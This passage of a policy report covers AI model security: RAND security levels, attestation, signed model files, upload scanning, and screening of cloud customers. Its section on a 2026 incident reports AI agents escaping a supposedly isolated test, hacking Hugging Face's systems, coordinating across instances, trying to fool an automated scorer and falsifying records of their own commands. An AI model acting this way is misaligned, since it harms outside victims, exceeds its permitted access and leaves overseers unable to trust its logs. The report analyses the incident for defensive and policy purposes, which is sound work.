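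The hospital company can require a second sign-in step, limit which employees can change the model, and keep a clean copy. But it can't guard the building, vet the cloud company's technicians, update the firmware or strengthen the barriers between customers. It also can't turn on a chip protection if the provider bought chips that lack it. Only the provider can do these things, and a customer usually has to take the provider's word that it has done them.

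### The RAND security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level adds to the measures required by the one below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A second sign-in step, access logs, basic staff training |
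| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, frequent checks against a known good copy of the system |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
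| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

The upper levels also require several independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. Level 3 requires two layers, level 4 requires four and level 5 requires eight.

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest ones. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5.

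The levels cover only theft, because RAND deliberately left out tampering. The hospital company got its model from a public hub, and it needs its own copy to be unaltered. RAND says there is no value in securing particular copies of a public model, but that is true only if the aim is secrecy. Some of RAND's measures protect only secrecy, while others, such as restricting access and comparing the system with a known good copy, also help against tampering.

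*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for level 5. It is a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading developers. The plan is designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Machines that can read the weights would be kept in a "weight enclave" inside a single building, run only approved and signed code, and have no connection to any outside network. Hardware at the enclave's boundary would limit how fast data can leave.

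Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights take up one terabyte and the cap is 100 kilobytes per second. The cap would allow roughly 17,000 words of text every second, but copying the weights would take almost four months. Copying a 16-gigabyte model would take less than two days, and according to the draft, the cap works only when the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. The cap also does nothing about sabotage, because someone who alters the weights doesn't need to send them anywhere. The rules on signed code and two-person approval of critical operations are more useful against sabotage.

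A hospital couldn't use a model on a network with no outside connections. The draft is mainly for developers that use their best models privately, to automate their own research. The task force wants them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to do so. It has started with what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

Current chips don't protect models well enough. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the machine's main processor for some of their protections, and chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues advise organisations to press chip makers for better features while the chips are still being designed. A hyperscaler that buys chips by the hundred thousand can do that, unlike a hospital supplier.

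In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should work on. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and tamper-proof hardware for storing weights ranked eighth. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits, and they disclose that the recommendations on those subjects could bring the company business. They don't list the recommendation on confidential computing as a conflict.

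RAND has since extended its approach to research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal them and notes that some ideas can leak in a brief conversation, which data-centre security would not prevent.

### Attestation, step by step

Confidential computing encrypts a customer's software and data while the machine is using them, with keys that the cloud company's own administrative software never holds. Attestation lets the customer check from a distance that this protection is on, and what software is running behind it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes one such system, which combines an Intel processor with Nvidia's AI chips. If the hospital company rented it, the process would go roughly like this:

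1. The hospital company prepares its software and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. When the rented machine starts, the Intel processor measures the software, which means that it calculates the fingerprint of what it is actually loading.
3. The hospital company sends the machine a new random number, so that nobody can answer with an old recording.
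4. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement and the random number. The Nvidia chip signs a separate report on its own state. Both use keys that trace back to the manufacturers, so the cloud company doesn't sign anything.
5. The hospital company checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the measurement with the fingerprint it calculated at the start.
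6. If everything matches, the hospital company sends the key that unlocks its weights.

A successful check proves that genuine chips, with their protections on, loaded exactly the expected software. An administrator at the cloud company who tried to read the patients' notes or change the running model would find only encrypted memory.

The measurement doesn't automatically prove anything about the weights, because a machine usually loads them afterward. The measured software therefore has to contain the fingerprint of the correct weights and refuse to load any others. With this check in place, the hospital company's model file, which an intruder overwrote using an employee's password, would have been rejected the next time the machine loaded it. The assistant would have stopped working instead of leaving out allergies. But if the same password had let the intruder change the expected fingerprint,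 the altered file would have passed the check.

A managed service is harder to check because the provider writes the software, so the customer doesn't know what the measurement should be. Apple addressed this in Private Cloud Compute, the system it announced in 2024 to run AI requests from its phones and computers. Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a public log, along with the software itself for researchers to inspect, and its devices send data only to servers whose software is in the log. A developer could similarly publish a secret model's fingerprint without revealing the weights. The hospital company could then confirm that the large model it pays for is the one that answers. A legitimate change, such as lowering the model's precision, would need a new fingerprint, so the provider would have to disclose it.

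Attestation is less useful for safeguards and logs. If the filter against dangerous dosage advice is part of the measured software, an engineer can't quietly remove it, but the measurement doesn't show whether the filter works well. The software can number and sign each log entry, which exposes entries missing from the middle of the record but may not expose entries missing from the end.

The most serious weakness of attestation is that it can be defeated by someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the keys that sign attestations. An attacker could then pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks were outside the scope of their protections. But a cloud provider has physical access to its own servers, so attestation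 works better against hackers and rogue remote administrators than against a provider that decides to cheat. Even so, the provider would have to tamper with its own hardware and keep its technicians quiet, which is much riskier than changing a setting.

### What confidential computing costs

The check takes little time. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for a complete attestation, and a machine doesn't need one for every request.

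Encryption slows the machine down more. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the main causes of the slowdown on Nvidia's H100 chips are the encryption of data moving between the main processor and the AI chip, and a delay each time the processor gives the chip a new task. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model, and close to zero for large models and long texts. At 7%, a company that spends $1 million a year running its model would need about $75,000 of extra capacity.

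The protection slows some uses more than others. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which swapping one model for another took longer with the protection on. That would affect a managed service that offers dozens of models on the same machines.

The older H100 chip doesn't encrypt its own memory or the direct links between chips, so a large model spread over several H100s has to send its data by a slower route to keep it protected. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts those links. A provider that wants to offer strong protection for large models therefore has to buy new chips, but many customers will keep using the old ones for years.

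### Signed model files

Attestation covers a model while it runs. A signature covers the file on its way from the publisher to the user, and it works like this:

1. The publisher calculates the fingerprint of every file in the model and puts them in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list with a private key. Alternatively, a service such as Sigstore can tie the signature to the publisher's verified account and record it in a public log.
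3. The user recalculates the fingerprints, checks the signature, and checks that the signer is the publisher they expected.

The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models in April 2025, after working with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. The main drawback is the time it takes to read a very large file. If the publisher keeps its signing key away from the hub, an intruder who takes over the hub can replace the model but can't produce a valid signature for the replacement.

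A signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show whether the signer is honest, whether the model is good, or which model a service is running. It also fails if users don't check the signer's name. Mithril Security could have signed its altered model under its misspelled name. Casual users couldn't easily tell the fake repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter from the real one, and the security site infosecge advised anyone who had run the fake's files to reinstall their whole system. A hub can help a lot by checking signatures automatically and displaying the signer's verified name, because most people won't run the tool themselves.

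### Scanning uploads

Providers can scan model files for dangerous code. Hugging Face scans uploads itself and works with Protect AI, a security company. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in about 51,700 models. Not every flag means an attack, since legitimate models can also contain unusual code.

Scanners can also miss malicious models. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two on Hugging Face that the hub's scanner hadn't flagged. Using a file format that can't carry code is more dependable. Hugging Face developed one, safetensors, which stores only a model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

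Neither solution would detect an instruction to leave out allergies, because it would be part of the numbers that make up the model. There may be no general way to detect such instructions. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a hidden behaviour that no practical amount of testing with sample inputs would reveal. A hub can reasonably promise to scan for malicious code and to show who published a model, but it can't promise that the model is free of hidden behaviour.

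### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the hub during an OpenAI test that Hugging Face had no part in. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym, and had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The test environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent.

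The agents reached the internet on July 8. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, gained administrator access to one group of connected machines, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also changed one private code collection, but the change never made it into Hugging Face's live software.

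The damage to customers was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to hacking benchmarks.

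OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* through METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and were looking for ways to cheat.

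Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues are probably closer to the truth, because they could read the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had to work from the traces the agents left.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents made the record show a different command from the one they ran, though only on a small scale. A provider that relies on logs to find out what an agent did therefore needs to write them somewhere the agent can't reach.

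The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI didn't pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

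OpenAI had early warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an earlier run of the same test, and the staff on call advised against stopping the run because they saw no need. On July 5 OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system and shut it down, but resumed the tests two days later. Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the attack with its agents on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

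Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials, tightened its controls and reported the break-in to the police. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* says the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered benchmark code around the systems, and staff often couldn't tell it from hidden attack tools. When staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the logs, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines.

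Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But Hugging Face was in a similar position to the bank robbed with a stolen model. It still had to pay for an emergency rebuild, and it had never had a chance to inspect OpenAI's test environment or negotiate how secure that environment should be.

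The agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to anyone on the internet, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said that its platform and the barriers between its customers had held. So the provider did its part under the shared responsibility model, but its customer was careless and another company was harmed. Those barriers protect a cloud's customers from one another, so protecting people outside the cloud also requires somebody to notice when a rented machine starts attacking them.

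The break-in strengthens the case for signed models. People who downloaded a model that week have to rely on Hugging Face's statement that it found no tampering. The statement is credible, but the intruders had administrator-level access to some of the company's systems, and a publisher's signature would let people check for themselves. Inside OpenAI, agents replaced a trusted piece of test software with their own version in a store that other machines could download from. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement. A machine that checks the publisher's signature before running such software would reject this kind of replacement.

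### Which measures need an outside push?

Providers will probably scan uploads and maintain strong barriers between customers without anyone forcing them to. Scanning is cheap and protects the hub's own machines, and a failed barrier could drive away every customer at once. Confidential computing also has a market, since banks and hospitals will pay to keep their data from the cloud company. By 2025 Microsoft and Google were renting out H100 chips with it turned on. But small customers often won't know to ask for it, so a large public buyer, such as a national health service, could help a lot by requiring it in its contracts.

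Providers have less reason to let customers verify a managed service. Attestation would slow the service somewhat and keep providers from changing models quietly. An honest provider could use it to win business from dishonest ones, but only if customers checked, and few run even the cheap audits available now. Developers could push for attestation, because a badly run copy harms their model's reputation.

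Another weakness is that cloud companies don't fully disclose security flaws they can fix without any action by customers, according to the Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank. Microsoft and Google agreed in 2024 to publish the critical ones, but each company decides for itself which flaws are critical. A company that reveals a flaw nobody else knew about gets bad publicity and little in return, so companies are unlikely to disclose more unless a rule requires it. Such a rule would also help other providers, since clouds that use the same open-source software can have the same flaw. The Atlantic Council is particularly worried about newer companies that specialise in AI, which may have less mature security, and about customers who accept weak security because chips are scarce.

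RAND's upper security levels are the hardest to justify commercially because they slow research, require special buildings, and give much of their benefit to people who would otherwise suffer from a stolen model. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in security measures that companies can't justify on their own, although Irregular could gain from that too. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort in the United States.

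Requiring level 5 from every provider would be premature, since the standard is still a draft and the experts disagree about whether it would work. Level 3 is a more reasonable minimum for any company that stores the weights of the most capable models, because it is the lowest level that covers insiders. The hospital company's weights are mostly public already, so its money would be better spent on signed files, a fingerprint check whenever the model loads, and logs that neither an intruder nor the provider can rewrite without being detected.

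## Should providers screen and report their customers?

Signed files and encrypted memory protect a model from intruders, but they don't stop a customer from renting machines to run stolen weights or attack a bank. To stop that customer, a provider first has to know who is renting. Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities, which is known as know-your-customer (KYC) checking. American cloud companies check that customers can pay, and sanctions bar them from serving certain people, but no general rule requires them to verify who is renting AI chips.

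### The 2023 proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) is the most detailed early plan for such a rule. It proposes that the US government require checks on any customer, American or foreign, that uses enough compute to develop one of the most capable models. The scheme would mainly cover cloud companies, but it could also cover companies that train models on their own chips. Otherwise, Google could train a model in-house without the checks that a rival would face for renting the same machines.

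The threshold would be a total number of calculations, initially set at about the number developers used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Only a handful of models had reached that level in 2023. The government would review the threshold regularly, because better methods let developers get the same results with less compute.

A provider would have to do the following for customers above the threshold:

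1. Establish which company is buying, from its registration papers, directors and tax number, and check these against government registers.
2. Identify its senior staff and its beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it.
3. Ask what the compute is for, and who else will use it if the customer plans to sublet.
4. Watch for changes that don't fit the stated purpose, such as a customer who said it would run a finished model and then seems to be training one.
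5. Report customers who match a "high-risk" profile written by the government.
6. Keep records of whom it served and whom it refused.

Signs of high risk would include being on a US sanctions or export list, having strong ties to a "country of concern", using money of unclear origin, and requesting far more compute than today's best models needed. The first three would identify a suspicious buyer of almost anything, and only the last has much to do with AI.

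Providers would track each customer's total and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few surprises, because anyone who needs thousands of connected chips has to book them in advance and negotiate with a sales team. They also expected most customers to use either far less than the threshold or far more.

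Some proponents of screening and reporting prefer it to a ban on foreign customers, partly because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, while a government can't recall a chip after export.

Egan and Heim also thought that requiring a real legal entity behind each account would make it harder for a rogue AI system to rent compute. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that this protection is limited. The agents worked partly from a hijacked application, and its owner, a Modal customer, would presumably have passed any identity check.

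### What a provider can learn from the bill

Cloud companies charge for chips by the hour, so they already have most of what they need to estimate how much computing a customer has done. The total is

$$C = N \times t \times s \times u$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $t$ is the time in seconds, $s$ is the chip's top speed in calculations per second, and $u$ is the share of that speed the customer actually achieves. The bill gives the first three. The provider has to guess the fourth, or set it to 1 and get an upper limit.

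A cloud provider can notice a customer using enough computing power to train a very large model without reading anyone's files. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips that can each do $10^{15}$ calculations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% of that speed. It would take about 145 days to reach $10^{26}$ calculations, the level at which a 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report their training. At a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $139 million.

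Power use can help a provider tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. The bill doesn't show this, since both can use thousands of chips. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training typically keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, while the power used to answer requests rises and falls unpredictably with demand.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed detecting training reliably without invading customers' privacy as an unsolved problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) cited classifiers that recognised training 95% of the time across ten kinds of model. But these results came from customers who weren't trying to hide what they were doing, and Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against people who disguise their work.

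Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Their classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia's chips already report, including temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. It works without access to the model or the data. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, it was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training runs and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training.

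The researchers then disguised training using 20 families of techniques, and tested the classifier on each family without having shown it examples from that family. Average accuracy fell to 92.2%. The detection rate was below 90% for five families, and the classifier missed the hardest disguise more than half the time.

A cloud company can trust these readings when it watches a customer because it controls the software that collects them, but it could also falsify them, so a government inspector who suspects the company can't rely on them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, addressed this problem with a probe that an inspector could clamp around a chip's power cables. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training. A toughened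 version of their method detected at least 99% of the training under three of them and 48% to 88% under the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule designed for that disguise. However, they tested only one chip, and an inspector would need access to the building and probably a permanent presence there.

Providers can now detect training well enough to know which large customers to question. Detection is much less useful for identifying which of them are dangerous, because a drug company training a model to design medicines and a criminal group training one to design poisons could produce the same power readings.

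### Why run-time compute weakens the threshold

Training thresholds treat a model's abilities as more or less fixed once training ends, but models now do better on hard problems if they reason for longer or make many attempts, which uses compute at run time. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that takes $10^{26}$ calculations of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only $10^{24}$ if it works longer on each answer. Its developer would then be at 1% of the threshold. The paper found that the training thresholds in the EU's AI Act and Biden's order did not mention run-time compute.

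*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how running small models for longer helps them catch up with larger ones. Using a method that combines many attempts, a four-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Malicious users may therefore not need to trick a well-guarded commercial model, because they can get similar results by running an open-weight one for longer.

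Adding a threshold for run-time compute would be a poor way to identify dangerous customers, because total run-time compute mostly reflects how popular a service is. A homework helper with ten million users needs far more of it than a gang with one hacking tool. A threshold low enough to catch the gang would also cover thousands of harmless businesses.

Compute is still a reasonable trigger for checks on companies that train the largest models. For other customers, a better basis is what they can do with the model. A managed service could check a customer who wants a model with relaxed hacking safeguards more closely than one who wants summaries, even if the second spends a thousand times as much.

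### Most alarms would be false

Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, ten of whom are dangerous. Suppose also that its screening test catches 90% of the dangerous customers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and no study has shown that anyone can build a test this good.

The test flags nine of the ten dangerous customers. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990, or about 1,000 customers. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged customers is dangerous. If staff spend ten hours on each case, finding those nine takes about 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five or six people.

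The provider can improve on this by applying a second test to everyone the first one flags, or by testing only its largest customers. Assume that the second test is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, and that two of the ten dangerous customers are among the largest 200.

| Method | Dangerous customers flagged | Harmless customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
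| One test for everyone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two tests for everyone | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| One test for the largest 200 | 1.8 | 2 | 48% |

The second test is less useful than it looks, because real tests tend to be wrong about the same customers. An honest start-up with foreign investors and an unusual workload may fail both. The size limit gives equally accurate flags for much less work, but it leaves eight of the ten dangerous customers unexamined. A compute threshold has the same weakness.

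In the example, a flag raises the chance that a customer is dangerous from one in 10,000 to about one in 112. That is enough to justify a phone call or a request for documents, but not a report to the government that names the customer as a suspect. If the law punished providers for every missed case, they would send all 1,009 reports and make the nine that mattered hard to find, as tends to happen with banks.

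The provider can also choose how sensitive the test is. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms to catch every run, while a cloud company would want to avoid bothering honest customers. The law therefore has to address acceptable error rates, or each provider will choose the setting that suits its business.

### American rules so far

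The United States has been trying to write a customer-screening rule since January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The aim was to stop foreign hackers from renting American machines for their attacks. President Biden's October 2023 order added a requirement that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models.

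In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have applied to all American sellers of infrastructure as a service, and through them to foreign resellers. Each would have needed a written programme for collecting a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and for identifying its beneficial owners. A provider that learned of a foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks would have had 15 days to report it. The department could also have restricted or banned accounts for particular people or countries.

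The proposed rule was about foreign customers, but a provider would have had to check everyone to find out who was foreign. It also applied to providers of any size, so a small hosting company would have needed an identification programme even if it rented out no AI chips. The proposal would have exempted providers from the identity checks if they had a good programme for detecting abuse. This is sensible because a criminal with forged papers can pass an identity check but may still behave suspiciously afterwards.

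The department hadn't issued a final version when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. That removed the basis for the AI reports, but Trump's 2021 order, which called for the identity checks, remained.

The Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone ships an advanced chip to China, but that power doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents the same chip in an American data centre, because nothing is shipped. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control that kind of access too. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate didn't. The House passed the current version on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and sent it to the Senate. A cloud company could hardly obey a licence rule without knowing who its customers were, though the bill itself doesn't set out identity checks.

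The issue was still open in December 2026. *Microsoft head urges Congress to mandate US AI safety testing laws*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post that month, describes policymakers as increasingly focused on whether Chinese firms can get computing power through American clouds.

### Microsoft's plan and its critics

On December 8, 2026, Microsoft asked Congress to make customer checks compulsory. Its president, Brad Smith, made the case in a blog post, *AI safety can't wait* (2026), and the company published a longer white paper with the same title. Customer screening is one of the five steps Microsoft proposed. According to Constantin's *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (2026), the others are legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, government tests of the most advanced models before release, better response to incidents and closer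 international cooperation.

Microsoft's white paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for "risk-based" checks at several points in the supply chain. Providers would identify who gets "frontier-scale compute or elevated access to high-risk capabilities" and who ultimately controls that access. They would also watch for signs of "compromise, evasion, or serious misuse".

The white paper's plan improves on the 2023 proposal in two ways. Checks can be triggered by access to dangerous capabilities as well as by the amount of compute, so the plan could reach a customer who runs a powerful model on a few machines. It also covers "compromise", which includes an intruder taking over an honest customer's account. This may have happened to the hospital company and certainly happened to Modal's customer. But the white paper's summary leaves the difficult numbers to legislators, including how much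 compute counts as "frontier-scale".

Critics replied the same day. In *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, Endicott (2026) accused the company of "glaring double standards" and said its push for rules looked more like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals".

The charge of hypocrisy is partly fair on customer screening, because Microsoft has advocated it since 2023 and could question its own customers without a law. But there is a legitimate reason to want a law, which would also bind rivals that might accept customers Microsoft refused. *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) reports Smith's view that the technology industry has built a system that nobody in it controls or feels fully accountable for, though a company can hold that view and still contribute to the problem.

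The charge that Microsoft wants to shut out rivals is harder to assess. Microsoft wants to exempt open-weight models from the government tests, to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. According to Constantin, Smith also told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the most advanced compute might belong in a national laboratory rather than at a company like Microsoft. Neither position looks like an attempt to shut out competitors. Customer screening might still have that effect, because a large cloud company can afford it more easily than a small one. A good test of Microsoft's sincerity would be whether it accepts the same checks, with an outside inspector, for its own training runs and OpenAI's, since it partly owns OpenAI.

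### Export control and safety need different checks

Governments want to know about cloud customers for export control and for safety, and the same law may not serve both purposes. Export controls are meant to keep a rival country from gaining an advantage, so they depend on who the customer is and where its owners live. Safety rules are meant to prevent harm, so they depend on what the customer does.

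Export control and safety require different checks. A Chinese retailer that trains a model to recommend shoes would be a concern for export control but not for safety, so a system that looks only for dangerous behaviour would have no reason to stop it. A system that checks only foreigners would miss an American citizen who uses a rented machine to plan an attack on a water company, which would be a safety concern but not an export control one.

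| Proposal | Customers covered | Main aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Anyone who uses enough compute to train a leading model | Both | Research proposal |
| Commerce Department rule, 2024 | Foreign customers of American clouds | Stopping cyberattacks and tracking foreign AI training | Not final when Trump revoked one of the two orders behind it |
| Remote Access Security Act, 2026 | Foreign users of controlled chips | Export control | Passed by the House |
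| Microsoft's plan, 2026 | Customers with very large compute or access to dangerous capabilities | Mainly safety | Put to Congress |

The same identity check can serve both safety and the effort to limit China's access to AI, and supporters of each aim have an incentive to combine them. Reuters notes that Microsoft's mandate would add to American efforts to limit that access. This makes the mandate more popular in Congress but could make it less effective as a safety measure. Other governments will hesitate to copy a rule, or to share warnings under it, if they think it is meant to protect American dominance. Staff who trace Chinese shareholders also have less time to investigate a domestic customer whose machines have started scanning hospitals for weaknesses.

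### Privacy and the US Constitution

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that this protection doesn't cover the records a bank keeps about its customers, because the customers have shared that information with the bank. Two years earlier, the Court had upheld the main record-keeping rules for banks. A cloud customer's name, payments and chip-hours are similar to bank records, so a law that made providers keep them would probably survive a challenge.

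Courts have treated the contents of a customer's files differently. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the police generally need a warrant to read emails stored with an internet company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the *Miller* reasoning to long-term records of a mobile phone's location, because they reveal so much about a person's life. A log of everything someone has asked an AI model could reveal even more.

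The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict private companies that search on their own initiative. But in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules had strongly encouraged them. It then upheld the tests as reasonable. If Congress ordered cloud companies to scan their customers' files for dangerous work, courts might also treat the companies as government agents. Requiring them to record who rents how many chips would carry much less of this risk.

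In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they complied. A screening law that let officials inspect a cloud company's customer records would need to give the company that chance.

Ordinary legislation also limits what providers can report. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that store data for the public from volunteering customer records to the government, with exceptions for emergencies and for customers who consent. A cloud company that reported suspicious customers on its own initiative could therefore break the law. Congress would have to pass a law authorising the reports, and that law could also specify what they may contain and how long the government may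 keep them.

These limits fit the moral argument about authority well. Collecting sales records about a company that spends $139 million on compute is a small intrusion compared with reading a doctor's requests to a medical assistant. *Beyond Training* similarly distinguishes monitoring each request, which directly affects the user's privacy, from monitoring a training run, which doesn't.

### Ways around the checks

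A customer can stay below a threshold by splitting its work among providers. If the first warning comes at 50% of the threshold, a customer who buys 30% from each of four providers will reach 120% without triggering a warning. People split bank deposits in the same way after the United States began to require reports on cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress eventually made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the reports.

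Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customer lists. They want official guidance first, because competitors who share such information could break antitrust law. They also mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. It works only if the customer uses the same name with each provider. The largest training jobs are inconvenient to split across providers because they run much better on chips connected within one cluster.

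Shell companies make customers' names unreliable. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American register of beneficial owners would help, and companies began reporting to it in January 2024. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting. Providers would now have to collect the owners' names themselves, with less to check them against.

Resellers are a bigger gap in screening, because a provider can fully verify a reseller and still learn nothing about the people who use the machines. The unofficial resellers of GPT-5 show how easily such a business can grow. A screening law could require resellers to make the same checks as providers and keep the results for inspection. This would work for a large reseller in Germany with a reputation to protect, but probably not for an anonymous one that closes after six months.

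Customers can also switch to foreign providers. American companies own most of the large clouds, so a purely American rule would have wide effects, but Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acts alone, it could push privacy-minded customers towards countries with weaker rules. Microsoft proposes that governments agree on common minimum standards, including what triggers closer scrutiny and how to verify owners. The United States has some power to encourage this because foreign clouds want American-designed chips, but using that power would again tie the safety rule to export policy.

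Open-weight models are the hardest case, because no provider sees a small one running on somebody's own machine. Large ones usually need rented machines, but a single server, far below any threshold for training, may be enough. Egan and Heim accepted this limit in 2023. They noted that some models already raised concerns about chemical weapons without needing much compute, and left those risks to other safeguards.

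These gaps weaken the case for screening, but some customers could exploit them more easily than others. A careful state intelligence service would get past most of the checks. A company that wants to train a leading model in secret would find it much harder, and so would an opportunist who steals a large model's weights but lacks the hardware to run them at scale.

### What screening costs small providers

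Identity checks have large fixed costs, such as software, lawyers and trained staff. If a programme cost $2 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a small cloud company with sales of $50 million, and 0.002% for a hyperscaler with sales of $100 billion. In practice, costs would rise with the number of customers, but small providers would still pay a larger share of their revenue, as small banks do.

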